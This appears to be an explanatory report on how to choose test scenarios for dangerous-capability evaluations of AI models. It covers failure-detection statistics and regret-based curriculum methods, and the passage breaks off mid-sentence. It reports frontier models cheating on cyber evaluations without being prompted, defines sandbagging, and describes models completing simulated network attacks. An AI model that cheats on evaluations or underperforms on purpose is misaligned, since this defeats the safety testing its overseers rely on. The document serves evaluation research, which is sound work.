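# Choosing test scenarios for dangerous-capability evaluations: regret-based selection compared with random sampling

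## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation look for, and why does the choice of scenarios matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators give the system such a task under controlled conditions, usually in a simulation, and record whether it succeeds or how far it gets. The companies that build the most advanced models test their own systems this way, and so do governments. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Private firms also run these evaluations. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested one of OpenAI's models on its own set of hacking challenges.

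### How a result bears on a threshold

Developers use these results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets capability thresholds and requires stronger security and deployment controls for models that reach them (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, with a High and a Critical threshold in each area. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

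The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI needs safeguards for a Critical model during development as well, and under the framework it commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

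In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. In September, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to be placed in that category, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

"Cannot rule out" reflects an asymmetry in this kind of testing. One success proves that the model can do the task, but a run of failures proves much less, because the evaluators may have allowed too little time, prompted the model badly or picked the wrong tasks. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's statement that it regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on capability, and objects that the whole point is to establish an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a company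 that wants to release a model without extra controls needs grounds for thinking that the model can't do the dangerous thing. No finite set of tests can prove this, but failures on a well-chosen set are stronger evidence for it.

Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* describes how evaluators can turn a concern into a test. They start with the decision that the result will inform, for instance whether to deploy a model. Next they describe a general route to harm, such as developers with no security background building attack tools, and narrow it to a concrete story, such as a developer using a language model to write ransomware and selling it to criminals. From the story they identify the few skills that most limit attackers, and they set the level at which each skill becomes dangerous. They must still choose which concrete test cases to run, because there are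 usually far more than anyone has the resources to run.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when evaluators push it, while propensity is what it does unprompted. The two need different tests, and what counts as an unwanted result also differs.

In a capability test, evaluators try to bring out the model's best performance with prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, a practice called elicitation. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, network access and explicit directions to attack. Later that year it switched off the cyber safeguards of two OpenAI models before testing them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Too little elicitation can hide a capability entirely. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every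 time on five of the six longest tasks under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). When AISI lifted the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

Propensity tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and measure whether it does so unprompted, so pushing it to misbehave would invalidate the result. AISI, for example, checked how often models cheated on its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

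In both kinds of test, a failure is the outcome the evaluators are looking for. In a propensity test, that is an unsafe action. In a capability test, it is completion of the dangerous task, which can be confusing because the model's success at the task counts as a failure.

Capability and propensity can each distort measurements of the other. A model that cheats to complete a hacking task may look more capable than it is. OpenAI defines sandbagging as the "ability and propensity" to perform significantly differently in a safety or capability evaluation than under real conditions. Sandbagging can hide a capability, and more trials of the same sort won't necessarily expose it.

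### Scenarios, trials and the budget

A scenario is one complete test case, made up of a task, a starting state and the rules of the environment. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a single large scenario. It is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) in which the model must get from initial reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as 32 steps in 9 milestones, with credit for each milestone the model reaches. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

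Changing the network, the goal or what the model is told at the start creates another scenario. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that evaluators could build, and it grows quickly. *RangeFactory* (2026), which presents a method for generating cyber ranges automatically, combines 287 attack chains with four network contexts to get 1,148 ranges. It also varies how much the model is told in advance, using three levels, which makes 3,444 scenarios by the definition above. All four models in the study did substantially better when they were told the target services and their published vulnerabilities, and moving from the lowest to the highest network scale cut their rate of complete success by about 10 percentage points.

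Evaluators can also change a scenario by accident. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy, a hardened range that AISI reported on in December 2026, let the models reach protected internal services from the start. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as an unintended "position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately.

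A trial is one attempt by the model at one scenario, and repeated trials can end differently even when the evaluators change nothing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running each of their set-ups ten times on 500 ordinary bug-fixing tasks, for 60,000 trials in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a set-up's best and worst run. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory remove the randomness from a model's output. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. The same distinction applies to hacking, where the at-least-once rate is the one that matters to an attacker who can retry.

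The budget is what the evaluators can spend on trials, in money, computing or time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168; for GPT-6 Astra the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Suppose a trial on each of RangeFactory's 1,148 ranges took as much time and money as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. One trial per range would then take about two years of running time and cost $193,000, and ten trials per range would take twenty years and cost $1.9 million. These figures are probably too high, because Zero Energy is unusually hard, and evaluators can save time by running trials in parallel. Even so, few would pay for this every time a developer has a new model. Building the ranges also takes effort, and in May 2026 AISI had two.

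### What ten attempts can show

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has access.

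In AISI's test, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The natural estimate of its true success rate on this scenario is 30%, but with only ten attempts that estimate is very uncertain. Assuming that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more completions in ten would still occur nearly 3% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would occur about as often.

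Ten attempts can miss rarer capabilities. A model that completes a task 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95^10), so an evaluator could accurately report "no completions" for a model that has the capability. A 5% success rate is still a concern if an attacker can start a hundred runs.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's 3 of 10. But if both versions had the same underlying rate, a gap of three or more completions in either direction would arise by chance about 37% of the time, given nine completions in twenty attempts. Small samples are much more informative when rates are extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, which puts the lower end of the interval at about 74%, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, so no more trials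 are needed to tell the two apart.

All of these intervals concern one scenario, and repeating The Last Ones more times would not show how the model would do on other scenarios. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April version of Mythos Preview could not finish it because it got stuck in the office-network part, before reaching the industrial systems. If AISI had built only Cooling Tower, it would have reported in April that the model could not complete a full simulated attack. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

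### Three aims

An evaluator with a small budget should decide how to use it based on what the result is for. The aim may be to find one failure, to find many different failures, or to estimate how often failures occur, and a plan that works well for one of these aims can work poorly for another.

If a single failure is enough to answer the question, the evaluator should test the scenarios where failure looks most likely and stop after finding one. The bias in that choice doesn't matter for this purpose. AISI needed only one completion to support its claim that Mythos Preview could carry out the whole attack on The Last Ones, so the other two completions weren't necessary for that claim.

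A developer that wants to repair its safeguards needs to find different kinds of failure, because it learns little from the tenth copy of one it already knows. Some thresholds also require variety. OpenAI's Critical definition refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems, so a hundred successes against the same server would not meet that part of the definition. In both cases, the evaluator has to spread trials over different scenarios and move on from a scenario once it has produced a failure.

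Estimating a rate is the most demanding of the three, because a rate depends on the scenarios used to measure it. The 14.1% for GPT-5.4 applies to AISI's mix of tasks, and a different mix could give a different figure for the same model. To estimate how often failures would occur in a wider set of situations, the evaluator must state how common each kind of situation is, then either draw scenarios in those proportions or correct for the difference afterwards.

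Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability and estimating how often it shows that capability can require different scenarios, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose the model always completes ten of 1,000 scenarios and never completes the rest, a true rate of 1%. An evaluator who guesses well and runs five of those ten will see the model complete all five. That is conclusive evidence of capability, but it overestimates the rate by a factor of 100. An evaluator who draws 50 scenarios at random has a sound method for estimating the rate, but also has a roughly 60% chance of seeing no completions at all.

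### Two ways of choosing

Random sampling draws scenarios from a stated distribution, regardless of earlier results. In stratified random sampling, the evaluator first divides the scenarios into groups, for example by type of attack, then draws a set number from each so that every group is tested.

Regret-based selection adaptively assigns the next trials to the scenarios where the tested model's estimated regret is highest. Regret is the best achievable score on a scenario minus the model's expected score on it. The best achievable score is rarely known, so people who use this method have to estimate regret. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a program picks practice tasks for an agent in training.

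## How likely are random and stratified sampling to find a rare failure?

Suppose an evaluator draws scenarios at random, runs the model once on each, and each trial has probability p of ending in failure. A single trial shows no failure with probability 1-p. If the trials are independent, all n of them show none with probability (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 - (1-p)^n

For small p, (1-p)^n is close to e^(-np), so the chance of seeing no failures depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. An evaluator who runs 1/p trials expects one failure but still has a 37% chance of seeing none. After 2/p trials that chance is 13.5%, and after 3/p it is 5%. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with p = 1/1,000.

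In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 trials, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required more than 300,000 trials, more than its entire training had taken. When they tested 50 versions of it at random, 36 never fell, so the results couldn't show which of the 36 was safest. The trials were quick, and random testing still took 77 hours on average to produce a fall, which is enough time for only about five trials on AISI's hardened cyber range.

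### What a clean record rules out

The same formula gives an upper bound on p when n trials produce no failures. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen 5% of the time, so (1-p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1-p) ≈ -3. When p is small, ln(1-p) is close to -p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting zero complications, and limited it to n above 30. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives an exact version, 1 - 0.05^(1/n), for early drug trials. With ten trials, the exact bound is 26% and the rule of three gives 30%. With 200 trials, both give 1.5%. Carter and Woolson also use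 the formula for planning. By their method, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

### Many scenarios once, or a few scenarios often

The scenario the evaluator draws and the outcome of the trial on it are both random. Each scenario has its own failure probability, and p is the average of these probabilities over the distribution.

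Bjarnason and colleagues tested a bug-fixing agent whose results show how much scenarios can differ. Its average chance of success was 34.4% per attempt, and it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts. If every task had offered the same 34.4% chance, it would have solved 88%. So the agent could do some tasks fairly reliably and had little or no chance on many others. Luck also mattered a lot within tasks, where attempts often diverged in the first few percent of their tokens and then went on to different solutions.

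For finding a first failure, new scenarios are at least as good as repeats if both take the same effort, because a scenario that has just passed a trial is, on average, slightly less likely to fail the next one than a new scenario is. In an invented example, 2% of scenarios fail 5% of the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. With 200 trials, running 200 scenarios once each has an 18% chance of finding a failure, running 20 scenarios ten times each has a 15% chance, and running one scenario 200 times has a 2% chance. Repeats do much worse if each scenario either always fails or never does. If 0.1% of scenarios always fail, running 20 scenarios ten times each has only a 2% chance of finding a failure.

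Building a new scenario usually uses some of the budget too, though. Suppose it takes as much of the 200-unit budget as nine trials. In the original case, 20 scenarios run once each now use the whole budget and find a failure 2% of the time. Ten scenarios run 11 times each also use the whole budget, but find one 8% of the time. An evaluator who builds cyber ranges is probably closer to this situation.

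Repeats also weaken the bound. If 20 scenarios run ten times each produce no failures, a bound that holds however the failures are distributed has to count scenarios rather than trials, which puts the failure rate below about 14%. Using n = 200 in the rule of three would put it below 1.5%, but that is wrong if each scenario either always fails or never fails, because the last nine trials on each scenario then add no information.

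Repeated runs are useful for showing which scenarios can fail at all. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran two small language models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times per prompt and then, separately, 150 times. The share of unsafe responses from Qwen 2.5 7B only changed from 7.50% to 7.54%, so the extra 800,000 or so responses added almost nothing to the estimate of the rate. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% both times, while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. Some of the increase may come from the automated judge, which disagreed with a human on 20% of a checked sample, because one wrong label in 150 is enough to count a prompt that never produced an unsafe response.

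### Dividing the scenarios into strata

To estimate an overall failure rate from a stratified sample, the evaluator weights the rate in each group, or stratum, by the group's share of all scenarios. The simplest way to divide trials among the groups is proportional allocation, where a group with 2% of the scenarios gets 2% of the trials. This stops the number of trials in each group from varying by chance, but otherwise differs little from random sampling.

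Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of trials among groups in the way that minimises the variance of the estimated rate. Each group h gets a number of trials proportional to N_h σ_h, where N_h is the number of scenarios in the group and σ_h is the standard deviation of their results, so larger groups and groups whose results vary more get more trials. For pass-or-fail results from one trial per scenario, σ_h is √(p_h(1-p_h)), where p_h is the group's failure rate. This is zero for a group that always or never fails and largest for a group that fails half the time.

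But σ_h depends on the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, guess it by running a smaller model ten times on every question and measuring how much its answers disagree. On ordinary question-answering benchmarks, this cut the mean squared error of the larger model's estimated score by up to 28% compared with uniform random sampling. They apply Neyman's rule cautiously, adding 0.75 to a guessed σ that can't exceed 0.5, so no group is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another (leaving aside rounding). They also prove that the estimate is unbiased under any allocation that gives every group at least one draw, so a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

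A bad guess can do much more harm when the goal is to find rare failures. In the invented case, suppose the evaluator suspects the right 2% of scenarios, makes them a separate "risky" group, and has 200 trials to spend, each on a different scenario. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure under four plans. The last column assumes instead that the suspicion is wrong and all the failures lie in the other 98%, with the overall rate still 1 in 1,000.

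| Plan | Trials in risky group / rest | Suspicion right | Suspicion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | varies | 18% | 18% |
| Proportional strata | 4 / 196 | 19% | 18% |
| Neyman, guessing rates of 5% and 0.1% | 25 / 175 | 72% | 16% |
| Half the budget in the risky group | 100 / 100 | 99% | 10% |

Proportional strata barely help, because they put only four trials in the risky group, each with a 5% chance of finding a failure. Putting half the budget in that group makes finding a failure almost certain if the suspicion is right, and cuts the chance from 18% to 10% if it is wrong. This plan beats random sampling as long as the suspicion has a better than 9% chance of being right. The Neyman plan uses a guessed failure rate of 0.1% for the supposedly safe group, which keeps most of the trials there, so a wrong suspicion lowers the chance of finding a failure by only two percentage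 points. An evaluator could also revise the guesses as results come in, which would make the plan adaptive.

The half-and-half plan is weaker than random sampling for ruling failures out. If it finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate is 2.9%, because only 100 of its trials cover 98% of the scenarios. Two hundred random trials without a failure give a bound of 1.5%.

### What random sampling provides that a search does not

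Under random sampling, the evaluator knows each scenario's probability of selection before any trial starts, so the average result is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate wherever the failures are, and the rule of three is valid. Stratified sampling keeps these advantages if every group gets some trials and the evaluator weights the groups correctly.

A search that targets scenarios where failure looks likely has no such guarantee. If it finds no failures, there may be none, or the search may have covered the wrong scenarios, and the evaluator can't tell which from the number of trials. The evaluator also can't estimate a failure rate from the results unless the search selected scenarios with known probabilities and importance weighting corrects for them.

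The guarantee covers only the distribution the evaluator sampled from, so results from two hand-designed cyber ranges can't bound the failure rate on cyber ranges in general. It also covers only the average failure rate, which can be the wrong quantity when an attacker chooses the scenario. A model that helps with one request in 10,000 has a very low failure rate, but it can still be dangerous if attackers can find that request and share it.

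### Extrapolating from a random sample

The rule of three can't support a bound much below 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, and a deployed chatbot may answer billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get past this limit by recording more than pass or fail. They measure the elicitation probability q of each query in a random sample, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses in every trial may still have a q of one in a million, and the highest values in a sample give some information about the values that a larger sample would contain.

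The method first turns each q into a score, ψ = -ln(-ln q), which rises with q and spreads out the tiny values. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is high enough. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of n future queries, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n and convert it back to a probability. With a sample of 1,000 queries, they fit the line to the top 1% through the top 0.1% and extend it to the top 0.001% to forecast the worst of 100,000.

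From the same line they forecast three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the highest q among n queries;
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries with q above a chosen threshold;
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. This is the detection formula again, with a different probability for each query.

The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Overall, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample.

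The misses seem large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. Still, forecasts this uncertain are better suited to choosing where to test next than to certifying that a model is safe.

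These results also come from a convenient setting. For most of the tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those containing a key word. Their predictions of whether the highest q would exceed 0.5 were correct 75% of the time in that test. In every test, the future queries came from the same distribution as the sample, which would not be true of attackers who adapt their queries to the model. There were also at most a thousand times as many future queries as sampled ones.

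The method also needs a smooth tail with enough non-zero values in it. In the invented case, a random sample of 100 scenarios would contain only about two that can fail, too few for a method that fits a line to ten values. For a long agent task, the evaluator also has no cheap way to measure q directly and would have to estimate it from repeated trials. Running 100 trials on each of 100 scenarios would cost about $1.7 million at $168 per trial, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

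## What is regret, and how do curriculum methods use it?

Regret-based selection comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Agents often do badly after small changes to their environment, so developers train them on many variants and have to choose which variants to use. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developer can easily specify that the objects may lie anywhere, but can't list every awkward pile or say how common each is.

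Automating this choice is called unsupervised environment design. The developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program called the teacher fills them in to suit the agent's current abilities. Each complete setting is a scenario, called a level in curriculum papers. The agent trains on it, its abilities change, and the teacher chooses again. The simplest teacher draws scenarios at random, which is called domain randomisation. Blocks scattered at random on a grid rarely form a maze, so the agent gets little practice with mazes.

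### The definition

A policy π is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Its expected return U(π, θ) is the total reward it collects on scenario θ, averaged over repeated trials, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. If π*_θ is the best possible policy for that scenario, the regret of π is

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) - U(π, θ)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when no policy could do better than the agent's. If the only reward is 1 for solving the task, and rewards are not discounted over time, regret is the best achievable success rate minus the agent's success rate.

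The best policy for a specific scenario can depend on facts that the agent has no way of knowing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent but need opposite turns. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns -1. An agent that turns each way half the time averages 0 in both mazes, so its regret is 1 in both. It can lower its regret in one maze only by raising it in the other, so high regret doesn't always mean that the agent could improve.

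### Impossible scenarios

A teacher could instead look for the scenarios where the agent scores worst. Three invented mazes show the problem with this.

| Maze | Best achievable success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route, rarely solved | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Short route, mastered | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A teacher that minimises the agent's reward picks the maze with the walled-off goal, from which the agent learns nothing, while a teacher that maximises regret picks the maze with the long route. If the agent had never solved the long route either, both mazes would give it the same reward and the first teacher could not choose between them, but the maze with the long route would still have higher regret.

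Dennis and colleagues saw this happen when they let a teacher push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once they removed the limits on the teacher's strength, a reward-minimising teacher drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.

Ignoring impossible scenarios isn't always right, though. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) study agents that must work with unfamiliar partners. They prefer to optimise the worst absolute score when results below some threshold are unacceptable, as with casualties in surgery. If every available policy causes harm in some scenario, regret there can be zero, but an evaluator may still need to know about the harm.

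### PAIRED: a second agent in place of the optimum

Nobody knows the best achievable return on most scenarios worth training on, so Dennis and colleagues use a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together: a teacher, the agent they care about (the protagonist) and a rival (the antagonist).

In each round, the teacher builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid. The protagonist and the antagonist then run several trials in it. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The teacher and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three networks update before the next round.

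If the teacher walls off the goal, both agents and the teacher score zero. To score above zero, the teacher has to build a maze that the antagonist solves better than the protagonist does. An agent's reward also falls the longer it takes to reach the goal, which favours the easiest such maze. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist scores 0.91 if it finds the goal after 25 steps and 0.55 if it needs 125. If the protagonist solves neither maze, the teacher scores higher with the shorter one. As the protagonist learns the short mazes, the teacher has to move on to longer ones, which produces the curriculum.

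Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. The PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a second hard maze in 18%. Agents trained by a reward-minimising teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how skilled the antagonist is. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the estimate is zero, just as it would be for an impossible one. The teacher can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

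### Prioritised Level Replay: scoring random scenarios

Training a teacher to build good scenarios is hard because the teacher gets one reward for a long series of choices. Prioritised Level Replay avoids this problem by having a random generator build the scenarios and only choosing which ones to reuse. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced it in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), the same year that PAIRED was introduced.

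At the start of each trial, the program decides at random whether to draw a new scenario or replay a stored one. The agent runs the scenario and learns from it. The program then computes a score from that trial and stores it with the scenario and the time. When it replays, it picks stored scenario i with probability

P(i) = (1 - ρ) P_S(i) + ρ P_C(i)

The program ranks all stored scenarios by score, from highest to lowest, and makes P_S proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). A smaller β concentrates replay on the highest-scoring scenarios. P_C is proportional to staleness, the number of trials since the scenario last ran. The weight ρ sets how much staleness counts.

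Suppose the store holds three scenarios, ranked first, second and third, which last ran 10, 30 and 60 trials ago. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.1, their replay probabilities are about 50%, 28% and 22%. Without the staleness term, they would be 55%, 27% and 18%. The method includes this term because the agent keeps learning, so an old score measures an earlier version of it. This reason doesn't apply when an evaluator tests a fixed model, although a score from a single trial is still noisy and may be worth checking.

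The method improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in a standard benchmark. It originally scored scenarios by the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return, whether the predictions were too high or too low, rather than by regret. The 2021 paper replaced this score with two estimates of regret. It also changed training so that the agent learns only from replays and runs new random scenarios only to score them.

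### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

Both estimates use the agent's value function V(s), its prediction of the return it will collect from state s onwards. After each step, the agent can compare that prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction. The difference is the temporal-difference error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount on later rewards. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up these errors from each step of a trial onwards, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages over the T steps:

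PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k-t) δ_k)

The parameter λ sets how much weight later errors get. Positive value loss measures how much better the trial went than the agent predicted, ignoring every point from which it went worse than predicted.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the result of the latest trial with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever had on the scenario:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max - V(s_t))

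It measures how far the agent's current expectations fall short of its own record.

For example, suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ and λ are both 1, and the agent predicts a return of 0.3 throughout. The inner sum in the first formula is then the actual return minus 0.3, so positive value loss is 0.7 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Maximum Monte Carlo is 0.7 in both cases, provided the agent has reached the goal at least once, and -0.3 if it never has.

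So a maze that the agent has never solved gets the lowest possible score from the first formula and a negative score from the second. Those scores are right if the maze is impossible, but if it is solvable, its true regret is as high as possible and both formulas still rank it at the bottom. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They propose a score that rises when a trial ends with a worse result than the agent's predictions during the trial suggested was achievable. Optimistic predictions can then give impossible scenarios a high score, so they set the score to zero for any scenario that the agent has never solved, which again scores solvable but unsolved scenarios too low. Telling an impossible scenario from a solvable one that the agent hasn't solved takes outside information, such as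 a stronger agent's results or a known solution.

Positive value loss also inherits any errors in the agent's value function. *PACE* (2026) notes that Monte Carlo estimates avoid this bias but have high variance and require a lot of computing. R_max can overstate what is achievable when luck plays a part, because one lucky trial sets the maximum.

An evaluator testing a language model usually has no value function, so the nearest equivalent of maximum Monte Carlo would be the model's best score on a scenario minus its average score over repeated trials. For a pass-or-fail task, that is 1 minus the observed success rate if the model has ever succeeded, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who selected tasks by this score would keep returning to tasks the model has solved only rarely and would not return to tasks it has never solved.

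### ACCEL: editing what scored well

Prioritised Level Replay can only replay scenarios that the random generator has produced. In a large space, hard but solvable scenarios may be so rare that the generator seldom produces one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which builds new scenarios by editing old ones.

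In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts from empty rooms. After the agent trains on a high-scoring stored room, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The agent runs the edited room once without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the room if its positive value loss is high enough. Over many rounds, these edits turn empty rooms into complicated mazes. On held-out test mazes, ACCEL agents had a near-perfect score on the paper's aggregate measure, while agents trained with Prioritised Level Replay stayed below 80%.

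ACCEL relies on the explicit assumption that a small edit changes regret only a little. Mead and colleagues describe a maze where this is false. A locked door acts like a wall if the agent can walk around it, but if it blocks the only route, the agent has to find a key first. Moving the door by one square can therefore turn an easy maze into one that the agent can't solve. Cyber ranges also have features like this door, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range.

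### Learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, proposed to stop estimating regret altogether. They had found that the common estimates follow the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so training kept returning to scenarios that the agent had already mastered. In its place they use learnability,

p(1-p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the scenario. They justify it as an expected improvement: p is the chance that a trial gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1-p is the room left for improvement. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, the quantity under the square root in Neyman allocation. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the variance interpretation to extend learnability to tasks with graded scores.

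Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. In the table above, the long route has a learnability of 0.09 and the mastered maze about 0.05. A maze that the agent solves half the time would score higher than both, even though its regret of 0.5 is well below the long route's 0.9. The two measures disagree most about a solvable maze that the agent never solves, which has a regret of 1 and a learnability of 0. Leaving out such a maze makes sense in training, because the agent would have no successes to learn from, but it is a serious omission in a search for the agent's worst weaknesses.

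By default, the training method runs the agent on 5,000 random scenarios, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random ones before measuring again. It beat domain randomisation, Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL in four environments. It needs many extra trials to measure p, but these took little time in the fast simulators that Rutherford and colleagues used. They also found that true regret worked well as a training signal in settings simple enough to compute it, so their criticism applies only to the estimates of regret.

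### The minimax-regret guarantee

Regret-based training has a theoretical guarantee, which papers often shorten to "robustness". It concerns the agent that comes out of training, and it depends on the training reaching a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither the agent nor the teacher can do better by changing its own strategy alone. For PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues also require the teacher and the antagonist, taken as a pair, to be the best possible response to the protagonist. The protagonist then has a minimax-regret policy, π_MMR, which means that no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. For every scenario θ in the space,

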